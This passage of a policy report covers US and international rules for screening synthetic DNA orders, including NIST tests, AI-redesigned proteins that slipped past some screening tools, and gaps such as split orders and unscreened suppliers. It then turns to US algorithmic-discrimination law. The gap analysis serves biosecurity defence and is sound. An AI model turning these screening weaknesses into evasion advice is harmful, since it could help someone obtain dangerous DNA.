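A shared database would make decisions more consistent, but someone would have to pay for it and update it as biologists publish new research. A detailed list of the most dangerous sequences could also help an attacker. The Common Mechanism, a free tool from the non-profit IBBIS, limits this danger by concentrating on known hazards. SecureDNA, another tool, converts both fragments of dangerous sequences and the customer's order into coded values called hashes, then looks for matches, so the supplier can't read the database and SecureDNA can't read the order.

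### From 200 nucleotides to 50

Screening software checks an order in overlapping stretches, or windows. The 2024 framework set the window at 200 nucleotides and called for reducing it to 50 by October 2026. The new policy also uses 50.

The change adds little computing work for a long gene. Our scientist's 1,200 nucleotides contain 1,001 windows of 200 nucleotides and 1,151 windows of 50, an increase of 15 percent. The increase is proportionally much larger for short orders. An order of 150 nucleotides is too short for a window of 200 but contains 101 windows of 50.

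Shortening the screened stretch from 200 nucleotides to 50 will probably add more to staff workload than to computing needs. A stretch of 200 nucleotides encodes about 66 amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, while 50 nucleotides encode about 16. A shorter stretch is less likely to be unique to a dangerous organism, so a match is weaker evidence that the order is dangerous. If the supplier sets its software to flag doubtful matches, staff will have more orders to review.

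For example, suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a day and each false alarm takes 20 minutes to review. If the software wrongly flags 0.5 percent of orders, the supplier needs about 17 hours of review a day, or two people. At 2 percent, it needs about 67 hours, or eight people. These rates are invented, but they show why a small change in the false-alarm rate matters to a supplier that promises fast delivery.

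Some participants in EBRC's workshops also worried that screening in 50-nucleotide windows could delay orders from companies that store digital files as DNA. In most of the discussion, participants treated the shorter window as feasible.

Screening shorter DNA orders lets suppliers recognise a dangerous gene when a customer orders it in pieces. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because scientists have become better at assembling genomes from short DNA. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that supports DNA screening projects.

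A shorter screening window doesn't help much if a customer splits an order among suppliers so that none of them sees all of it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, raised this objection to the new policy, as 王 reports. Suppliers could in principle pool their records to find split orders, but participants in the EBRC workshops gave this low priority because it would be hard to organise and would expose customers' confidential work.

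### NIST's test and standards

Until recently, suppliers had no independent way to check how well their screening worked. In early 2024, NIST began building a standard set of test sequences for this purpose under Executive Order 14110.

The first version of NIST's test set ran into the disagreement over best match. NIST expected tools to flag sequences from regulated organisms, but software makers had deliberately designed their tools to let harmless ones through. For the second version, NIST chose 1,000 clearer cases, each 200 nucleotides long. Half were dangerous and half harmless, with equal numbers from viruses and bacteria.

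NIST's researchers proposed that, to pass, a supplier should catch at least 95 percent of the dangerous sequences (its recall) and classify at least 75 percent of all the sequences correctly. The table shows a tool that barely meets both thresholds.

| | 500 dangerous sequences | 500 harmless sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 475 | 225 |
| Cleared | 25 | 275 |

This tool would pass even though it flagged 45 percent of the harmless sequences. NIST's researchers put more weight on recall because missing a dangerous sequence is worse than delaying a harmless one. A supplier could hardly operate with so many false alarms, although most real orders are probably easier to classify than harmless sequences from viruses and bacteria.

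Every software maker that took part met both thresholds on the sequences it received. Since NIST left out the ambiguous cases, the result shows only that the tools reached a minimum standard. EBRC's participants also wanted suppliers to take the test themselves, because a supplier can change the settings of the software it buys.

The new policy gives NIST a much larger job. It must write standards for screening, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, verify screening services, and test the safeguards of both services and suppliers by trying to evade them. NIST's original work was a two-year pilot, and a bill that would have authorised $5 million a year to continue it failed to pass in 2024. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST now has a lot to do in a short time.

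Hopkins recommends building on NIST's tests and aligning US requirements with those of the International Organization for Standardization. Suppliers sell across borders, so a common standard would let them meet several governments' requirements with one set of checks.

### AI-redesigned proteins

NIST's test used sequences from public databases. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers published a *Science* study of sequences that don't occur in nature. They used AI design tools to change the sequences of proteins of concern while keeping their predicted shapes similar. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, so some of the new versions might still work.

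Four screening tools examined the redesigned proteins, and some of the proteins passed. The tools' developers then updated their software, which improved detection. The study revealed a weakness in the software, but it did not show that any design that passed was dangerous, because the researchers worked only on computers and never made the proteins.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested the four updated tools on DNA fragments. They cut the DNA encoding 5,505 natural and redesigned proteins of concern and 1,036 harmless controls into pieces of 25 to 200 nucleotides, which produced roughly 870,000 fragments. Each tool received all the fragments for one protein at a given length as a single order, and the protein counted as detected if the tool flagged at least one fragment.

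Without further changes, two of the four tools performed about as well on fragments as on whole proteins, down to roughly 50 nucleotides. The third missed more proteins as the fragments got shorter, and the fourth produced too many false alarms at every length. Different versions of the third and fourth tools did better.

The researchers scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines missed threats and false alarms in one number:

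MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool classified correctly. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of missed threats. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. By comparison, the tool that barely passes NIST's test in the table above would score 0.55.

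These results are encouraging, but the selection of proteins made the test easier. Wittmann and colleagues used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length. The study therefore shows how much detection drops when the sequences get shorter, but not what share of all redesigned proteins the tools would catch. Several of the researchers work for companies that make screening software or sell DNA. The article doesn't identify the tools, so a supplier choosing software can't tell which did well.

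There is some reassuring laboratory evidence from a separate study in which researchers redesigned harmless proteins and tested them. Wittmann and colleagues report that the AI tools they tested may not be able to make a protein that keeps its function yet differs enough from the original to get past the updated screening software. A presenter at EBRC's workshops had found a similar pattern in published work on enzymes, where designs succeeded less often the more they differed from the natural sequence.

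These findings apply to the design tools the researchers tested, and newer tools will probably do better. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that advances in protein design will gradually weaken screening, but that screening may still keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years. Monrad and colleagues are more worried about the near term and warn that many current screening procedures may already be inadequate against AI agents unless developers update them again.

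### Screening by function

If AI can change a protein's sequence while preserving its function, the obvious response is to screen for function. A function-based system would flag a newly designed toxin even if its sequence resembled nothing in the database. It would also clear the scientist's enzyme, whatever organism it came from.

The simplest version adds information about function to existing databases. Biologists have developed several standard vocabularies for describing how genes contribute to disease. A supplier could use them to tell a toxin gene from an ordinary metabolic gene in the same bacterium, but the software would still have to recognise the gene by its resemblance to a known one.

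For longer sequences, software can predict the protein's shape and compare it with the shapes of known threats. This doesn't work for a short fragment alone, so software would have to predict the fragment's function directly from its sequence. Wittmann and colleagues say it's unclear whether that is possible for heavily altered fragments. They expect suppliers will also need to consider the customer and the other sequences ordered.

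Enzymes that help make a toxin can be hard to classify because they can closely resemble harmless metabolic enzymes, so flagging them could cause many false alarms. According to EBRC, a gene that directly encodes a toxic protein may be a greater hazard.

People must also agree on which functions are dangerous enough to flag. EBRC asked 40 workshop participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much different factors should count in determining a sequence's level of concern. The scale of possible harm averaged 4.4, the type of harm 4.3, and the species affected 3.6. Software can't apply these priorities until someone converts them into rules for particular sequences.

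Policy has moved faster than the technology. The 2024 framework was due to extend to harmful functions on 13 October 2026, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the promised guidance still hadn't appeared less than two weeks before that date. In July, Wittmann and colleagues wrote that no system that predicts function or considers the wider context was ready for use.

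### Tests of whether suppliers refuse

A supplier with good screening software can still make a bad decision if it chooses the wrong settings or accepts a weak explanation from a customer, so testing the whole process requires placing an order.

In one such test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA related to a dangerous virus to a fictitious organisation with no laboratory, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. The 36 included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and 24 of the 25 non-members, so membership made almost no difference in this test.

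The test shows a serious failure but not its cause. The software may have missed the sequence, or staff may have seen a flag and approved the customer anyway. EBRC describes this as a general weakness of test orders, since the tester sees only what was ordered and what the supplier did. An auditor with access to the supplier's records would learn more, but the supplier would have to share confidential customer information.

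A test with one kind of order also can't show how a supplier treats other orders. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a broader set of tests that EBRC planned for 2024 and 2025. The tests would vary both the customers and the sequences' level of risk, which should help separate failures of sequence screening from failures of customer checks.

IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a roadmap published in June 2026, sets a 2030 target for 90 percent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. In the test of 38 suppliers, only 5 percent withheld the order.

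### Benchtop synthesizers

A laboratory with its own benchtop synthesizer can make DNA without sending its sequences to a supplier. One manufacturer's machine makes short pieces of DNA in a few hours, according to The Scientist's *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements*. The manufacturer can check the buyer when it sells the machine, but without further controls it won't know what the laboratory makes.

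The health department's 2023 guidance recommends building checks into DNA synthesis machines. Users should log in, and the machine should screen each sequence, record what it makes and resist tampering. The guidance also recommends that manufacturers check customers who buy chemicals made only for these machines, which would give manufacturers another chance to notice a problem after selling a machine.

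Under the new federal policy, a covered machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised. It can work offline only in limited circumstances, under conditions that NIST has verified. Laboratories may not want to send unpublished sequences to an outside service. Systems like SecureDNA could reduce that concern, because they can check a sequence without revealing it.

Gronvall points out that the policy's controls apply only to new machines, although many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy older machines back. Monrad and colleagues consider benchtop machines a neglected problem and write that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing them.

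### Cost, delay and coverage

Suppliers can deliver short pieces of DNA within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week. Screening need not noticeably delay an order that passes automatically, but a flagged order has to wait for a person to review it. Gammack says screening delays some orders and is "operationally costly", though he gives no figures. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost "modest". Both could be accurate, because free screening software exists but specialists' time is expensive.

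Screening also takes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. If a supplier spends $2 to screen an order, that is 2 percent of a $100 sale but 20 percent of a $10 sale. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that this puts growing pressure on suppliers that screen voluntarily.

The market's rapid growth also makes the total screening workload a concern. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts American sales of synthetic DNA at $1.6 billion in 2024 and cites a forecast of $9.3 billion by 2034, or about 19 percent growth a year. AEI doubts that mandatory screening would let large suppliers drive out small ones, because the market is fragmented and cheap tools are available.

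Yassif estimates that consortium members have about 80 percent of the world market, so roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened. But market share may not match the share of orders, and some suppliers outside the consortium also screen.

Screening coverage looks different when measured by the number of companies instead of sales. By December 2024, only 12 suppliers, in four countries, had declared on a public list kept by Johns Hopkins that they followed the American framework. China has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. IFP's roadmap also sets its target by number of companies, aiming for more than 80 percent to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Counting companies makes sense for security because even a small supplier can fill a dangerous order.

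Suppliers that skip screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) describes this as a collective action problem and proposes that the industry develop enforceable standards. Gammack wants Congress to require screening. His company already screens its orders, so a legal requirement would cost it less than it would cost competitors that don't screen.

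## Who must screen DNA orders by law

No American statute requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Instead, the federal government tells scientists who accept its research money to buy from suppliers that screen. The legal duty falls on these customers, so a supplier that doesn't need their business can ignore the requirement.

Some older laws restrict what a supplier may make or ship. Since 2004 it has been a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without federal authority, and the ban also covers derivatives with more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. Anyone who holds DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of certain listed viruses must register with the government. Exporters need a licence to send certain genetic elements of listed pathogens abroad. A supplier that never screens could unknowingly break any of these laws. But a single gene from a dangerous virus usually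 falls outside the smallpox ban and the registration rules, and the export rules don't apply to deliveries within the United States.

### Voluntary guidance

In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins with this event and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, before any federal guidance existed.

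The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance in November 2009 and received 22 individual responses, according to its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The final version covered only double-stranded DNA, the form in which suppliers usually sell whole genes. HHS asked suppliers to check sequences and customers and to keep records for eight years, the time limit for prosecuting some terrorism offences.

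*Double-Edged DNA*, an older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, defended this voluntary approach, arguing that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves quickly. Both points are fair, but the voluntary guidance was also slow to change. The department issued its revision on 13 October 2023, exactly 13 years after the original.

The revised guidance added RNA and single-stranded DNA, and it addressed customers and resellers as well as suppliers. There was no penalty for ignoring it. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the guidance recommends that everyone who passes on a sequence of concern verify that the recipient is legitimate and keep a record of the transfer. For example, a professor who sent a toxin gene to a colleague at another university would be expected to record the transfer.

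### The 2024 framework

The first real requirement came from the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued in 2024 under Executive Order 14110. Federal agencies were to require recipients of life-sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened orders.

To qualify, a supplier had to take six actions, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) lists:

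- state that it followed the framework, either on a public website or directly to the customer and the funding agency;
- screen orders for sequences of concern;
- check the legitimacy of customers who ordered such sequences;
- report potentially illegitimate orders;
- keep records;
- protect its computer systems and information.

Makers of benchtop synthesizers had to meet similar requirements. They also had to report suspicious attempts to buy a machine, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024).

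The framework relied on the supplier's own statement. The government didn't certify suppliers, and a customer only had to find the statement before buying. If a supplier falsely claimed to screen, a scientist who bought from it in good faith had apparently still met the condition.

Agencies wrote the condition into their own documents. In *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the Department of Energy told its contracting and grants officers to apply the framework. A contract clause at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a federal laboratory in New York State, requires the contractor to obtain synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from companies that attest to following the framework.

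### What applied while the replacement was late

The framework's funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order called for "a commonsense approach" and screening that the government could verify. EBRC (2025) strongly supported that goal.

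The administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for all institutions that receive federal research money to use suppliers with strong screening of both sequences and customers, and for the government to enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' statements. It also proposed a way for suppliers to share information about potentially malicious customers, which would make it harder for a customer refused by one supplier to order from another. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* cites the plan as a sign that the administration considered screening a critical safeguard.

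The 90 days ended on 3 August 2025 without a new framework. The following June, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to the science office that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was still unclear whether a replacement existed. He asked for an answer by 17 July.

The 2024 framework remained in use, although ChinaTalk writes that the administration "nixed" it in 2025. The executive order directed officials to replace the framework without suspending it in the meantime. The Energy Department's letter was to stay in effect "until superseded or canceled", even though it cited Executive Order 14110, which Trump had already revoked. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, also applied the framework through its own notice, so a scientist with an NIH grant still had to buy from a supplier that claimed to follow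 it.

A supplier that had posted a statement had promised to follow a document that the White House intended to replace. It didn't know what the replacement would require, so it might reasonably have postponed buying new software. A supplier that had never posted a statement could legally keep selling without screening.

The framework's stricter terms on shorter sequences and harmful functions took effect on schedule, on 13 October 2026. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* had warned customers that the requirements for short pieces of DNA would tighten that month. The White House replaced the framework on 5 November.

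### The national policy of November 2026

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) keeps the basic method of the 2024 framework and adds official checks. A federally funded laboratory must buy from an "Adherent Supplier". The health department will work with the Department of Agriculture to publish a list of these suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the CITI Program, a company that trains research staff.

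To get on the list, a supplier must send its orders to a screener that NIST has verified and meet the other conditions in the table below. Its records must include its exchanges with customers. Manufacturers and resellers can meet these requirements jointly, so a reseller could presumably rely on the manufacturer's screening.

| Subject | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Recipients and subrecipients |
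| How a supplier qualifies | Its own statement | Meets federal requirements, using a screener verified by NIST |
| Shortest stretch screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who defines sequences of concern | The supplier's software, using official lists and rules | NIST maintains the list and the algorithm |
| Customer checks | Customers who order sequences of concern | Identity checks on customers generally |
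| Reports to authorities | From the supplier | From the screener, and from the supplier if a concern remains unresolved |
| Records | 3 years | 8 years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Controls on sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised |
| Government tests | None required | NIST tests screeners and suppliers by trying to evade their safeguards |
| Penalties | Ordinary grant and contract terms | Loss of funding, ineligibility for up to 5 years and possible fraud liability |

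NIST's role is the most important change. The 2024 framework let suppliers decide for themselves whether their software was good enough, but under the new policy they should at least be using the same list and meeting the same standard.

The two-part reporting rule also reduces a supplier's discretion. A supplier that wants to keep a good customer may be tempted to accept a weak explanation for an order. But if the screener has already reported the flag to the FBI, an investigator can compare that report with the supplier's decision. The rule's value depends partly on whether the FBI has enough people to read the reports.

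### Deadlines and the eleven months before them

NIH issued its instructions on 13 November. Grant recipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from Adherent Suppliers by 13 July 2027, and benchtop synthesizers by 11 October 2027, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's page of regulatory updates for its researchers. The deadlines are 250 and 340 days after the policy came out.

Until the new policy is fully in effect, NIH's older notice still applies. A scientist who orders a gene in early 2027 must therefore look for a statement from the supplier that it follows the 2024 framework, even though the White House has replaced that framework. Keeping the older notice in force avoids a gap in which grant recipients would have no screening requirement.

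The schedule depends on NIST, which must write standards and verify at least one screener before any supplier can qualify. The health department must then publish the list early enough for universities to change their purchasing systems. If NIST runs short of money or falls behind, agencies will have to postpone the July deadline or leave laboratories with few places to buy DNA.

Universities will do much of the daily work, including checking suppliers against the list, keeping purchase records, and finding out which laboratories already own a synthesizer. 王 reports that MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt expects the policy to create an enormous amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

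### Liability under the False Claims Act

The policy makes compliance relevant to the government's decision to pay a grant, so the False Claims Act can apply. Under that law, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

Suppose a university certifies that its laboratories follow the screening policy, but its administrators know that one laboratory buys from an unlisted supplier. That laboratory has a $600,000 grant and spends $300 of it on a gene from the supplier. The university could argue that the government lost at most $300. If a court accepted that the government would not have paid the grant had it known, the damages could reach $1.8 million, three times the grant.

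The law requires actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth, so an honest mistake does not create liability. The government would also have to prove that the violation was "material" to payment. In 2016 the Supreme Court called this a demanding standard and held that officials can't meet it simply by labelling a requirement a condition of payment. A university that bought one harmless gene from a non-compliant company would have a good defence.

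The act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. A laboratory manager who notices forbidden purchases could bring a case even if no official inspects the records. Universities that want to avoid this risk will probably block unlisted suppliers in their ordering software, which would enforce the policy more consistently than occasional lawsuits.

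### Buyers without federal money

The policy doesn't cover a start-up funded by investors, a private foundation's laboratory, or a person working in a garage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes a passage saying that officials should implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but finds no details or enforcement to support this.

An Adherent Supplier apparently has to screen only orders from buyers whom the policy covers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, nothing requires a supplier with both federally funded and private customers to screen the private ones.

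Many suppliers will probably screen everyone, because separating customers by funding would mean asking each one where its money comes from, and a supplier that made a mistake could lose its place on the list. Esvelt hopes the policy will lead to this, because screening everyone would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to obtain dangerous DNA.

A supplier that sells only to private customers has no such incentive. If another company earned a profit of $200,000 a year from university laboratories, and full compliance would cost it $300,000, it would make more money by giving up the universities. The policy could therefore divide the market into suppliers that screen and suppliers that choose not to, and an attacker would prefer the second group.

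Grant recipients need a public list to know which suppliers they may use, but anyone can use it to see which companies haven't qualified. That may make it easier for a malicious buyer to choose a supplier. Monrad and colleagues want screening rules to preserve enough uncertainty that such a buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might fill a dangerous order. Some unlisted suppliers will still screen, so an attacker couldn't be certain of success. Congress could remove the problem by requiring all suppliers to screen.

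Trump's 2025 order called for a strategy within 180 days that would include screening outside federally funded research, and for a legislative proposal if officials lacked the necessary powers. The November policy doesn't supply those powers, because it relies on the government's control over its own grants.

### The bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and require the executive branch to review its powers and plan how to fill the gaps.

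AEI notes that S. 3741 would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers, whoever pays for the order. The bill provides for audits and for tests in which someone tries to get past a supplier's checks. The maximum penalties would be $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to Fleetwood's hostile commentary, *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of sequences of concern after consulting other agencies, industry experts and researchers. Its rules would replace the federal government's voluntary guidance.

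The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026. The bill tracker PolicySoup, in *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), describes it as a measure to improve the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". It appears to be the bill that ChinaTalk attributes to August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat. ChinaTalk calls that bill narrower than the Senate's.

A third bill, H.R. 3029, would expand NIST's research to cover technical standards for managing the risks of engineering biology, including risks from the use of AI, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 3029*. It would help NIST write the tests on which mandatory screening depends, but the bill as described there wouldn't require anyone to screen.

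S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee and H.R. 10197 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and neither appears to have reached a floor vote. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the two bills combined and passed early in the next Congress. Its preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, including their sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years.

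### California's bill

California's AB 1864 sought similar requirements within the state, according to Gammack. It doesn't appear to have become law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote on 12 November that nothing requires suppliers to screen their private customers, which would be wrong for California if the bill had passed. If it didn't pass, it would have to be reintroduced, because the legislature's two-year session has since ended.

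Gammack credits California for acting but thinks separate state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. A customer in Los Angeles could have DNA delivered to a friend in Nevada and drive it home. A state could reduce this problem by regulating any supplier that sells to its residents, as California does with AI developers, but it would still have little power over a small company in another country. A state rule could have some national effect, though, because a supplier with many Californian customers might find it easier to screen all its orders.

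### The open letter of June 2026

Supporters of mandatory screening published an open letter on 3 June 2026, which appears in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories include life scientists, security experts and former White House officials. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. David Baker, who shared a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, also signed.

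They argue that AI may seriously weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's hands. They consider screening one of the most effective and least restrictive responses. They asked Congress to act during the current session and to make suppliers keep records, so that investigators could trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer.

The heads of the AI companies gave up very little by signing the letter because, as ChinaTalk points out, the burden of screening falls mainly on suppliers rather than on AI developers. A developer might well prefer a law about DNA to a law about what its models may tell people. But leaders of American DNA companies also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), written by a co-organiser of the letter. Their support is more persuasive because they would bear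 the cost of screening.

### Objections to a universal duty

Cost is the most common objection to screening, and it grows stronger as DNA gets cheaper. Some years ago, Gigi Gronvall said on KBIA, a Missouri radio station, that she wanted all federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, because screening would then help a company win customers. The November policy follows the same reasoning. A law covering all suppliers would also remove the price advantage of those that don't screen, although all customers would probably pay a little more.

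Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Large suppliers already screen orders, know the technical details and are likely to advise the officials who write the standards. These suppliers could favour a test their own software passes easily or paperwork a small competitor can't afford. Companies that sell screening software would also benefit from a rule requiring every order to go through a verified screener, because it would guarantee them customers.

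The government can't simply exclude these companies, because few other people know how screening works in practice. It can limit their influence by having NIST test every tool on the same sequences, publishing the results, and letting small suppliers qualify with free software. Hopkins herself wants the United States to expand its third-party screening industry, so she evidently thinks the risk is manageable.

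S. 3741 leaves details such as the screening length and the choice of pathogens to the Commerce Department, which could update them without a new vote in Congress. This helps answer the complaint that regulation is slow, since a statute that fixed those details would soon be out of date. The flexibility also gives officials considerable power over legitimate research, including work on vaccines, so the rules would need a quick way for scientists to challenge a refused order.

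### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. Much like the American guidance of 2023, it recommends that suppliers check sequences and customers, keep records and report suspicious orders. It is also voluntary, so a British supplier doesn't face a fine for failing to screen, though it may lose customers who care about security.

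The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the EU to screen orders, even when the customer uses private money. As an EU regulation, it would apply directly in all 27 member countries, so a buyer refused in Germany couldn't rely on weaker rules in France. The European Parliament and the member governments must still approve it. If they do so before Congress acts, the EU will have a broader screening requirement than the United States.

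Hopkins includes New Zealand among the governments with parallel efforts. A small country that imports most of its synthetic DNA has less to gain from regulating local suppliers, so it would need to control imports or tell its laboratories where to buy.

| Place | Main rule | Legally binding? | Private buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | On recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Not covered |
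| United States | S. 3741 | Not yet passed | Covered |
| Britain | Guidance of October 2024 | No | Included in the advice |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Not yet passed | Covered |

### Ordering from abroad

China has roughly a third of the world's synthetic DNA suppliers. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, regulates biotechnology in general terms but doesn't appear to set detailed rules for screening DNA orders. Some companies with large Chinese operations screen voluntarily, including GenScript, a founding member of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. ChinaTalk warns that a customer refused in the United States could send the same order to a supplier in a more permissive country.

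The package would be hard to stop at the border. Suppliers often ship a gene as a trace of dried DNA in a small plastic tube, and it looks the same whether it encodes a harmless enzyme or part of a virus. American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Even with protocols, they would have to sequence the DNA to identify it, which is impractical for every parcel.

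Hopkins expects American buying power to help spread screening to other countries, possibly without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will have to meet the new requirements to sell to federally funded laboratories. This should work well for large companies that sell to universities around the world, but it gives no incentive to small suppliers with no American customers or to suppliers that sell only to private buyers.

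S. 3741 would extend the screening duty to foreign companies that sell to any American customer, but the Commerce Department would struggle to collect a $750,000 penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States. It would have more success with customers and resellers inside the country. Neither the bill nor the November policy would cover someone who buys and uses the DNA abroad.

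ChinaTalk therefore wants the American and Chinese governments to discuss screening in their talks on AI. It argues that both countries would benefit from preventing a pandemic, and that neither would have to slow its AI companies to do so. It also considers screening relatively easy to verify. For example, each government could let the other place test orders with its suppliers and count how many shipped the DNA.

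## Rules against algorithmic discrimination

Discrimination by software often becomes visible only when someone counts the results of many decisions, whereas a DNA supplier can break a screening rule with one order. A rejected applicant rarely has the data to make that count.

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or religion, as when a landlord sets a screening program to mark down applicants with Spanish surnames. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule shuts out far more of one group than another. The Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971 that an employer can break the law with such a rule even without intending to discriminate, and Congress wrote this principle into employment law in 1991.

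To win a disparate impact case over hiring, an applicant must identify a particular practice and show that it harms a protected group more than others. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative.

Most disputes about AI discrimination concern disparate impact, since few companies give a model an applicant's race. A model can still pick up race or sex from a postcode, a school's name or a gap in employment.

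### The four-fifths test

In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact in hiring. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose a program that ranks job applications passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men:

30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

This ratio is below 0.8, so the employer would have to explain it. But the ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to justify the practice. It also doesn't show the cause. The program may be biased, or the two groups may differ in a qualification that the job really needs.

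The ratio also ignores the number of applicants.

| Women selected | Men selected | Ratio | Could chance explain the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.6 | Easily |
| 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 | Less than 1 chance in 100 |
| 4,500 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.9 | Almost certainly not |

In the smallest case, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.8. In the largest, the employer passes the test even though 500 more women would have been selected if women had been selected at the same rate as men. Courts therefore often also consider statistical significance.

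The result can also depend on whether the investigator compares success rates or failure rates. If a lender approves 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, but the lender refuses the second group five times as often as the first.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Older civil rights laws mostly rely on victims and officials to discover discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required companies to look for it and report it. The act set no numerical test for algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age, disability or limited English.

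The act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Both developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. A developer also had to:

- give deployers documents on the system's training data, known limits, bias testing and proper use;
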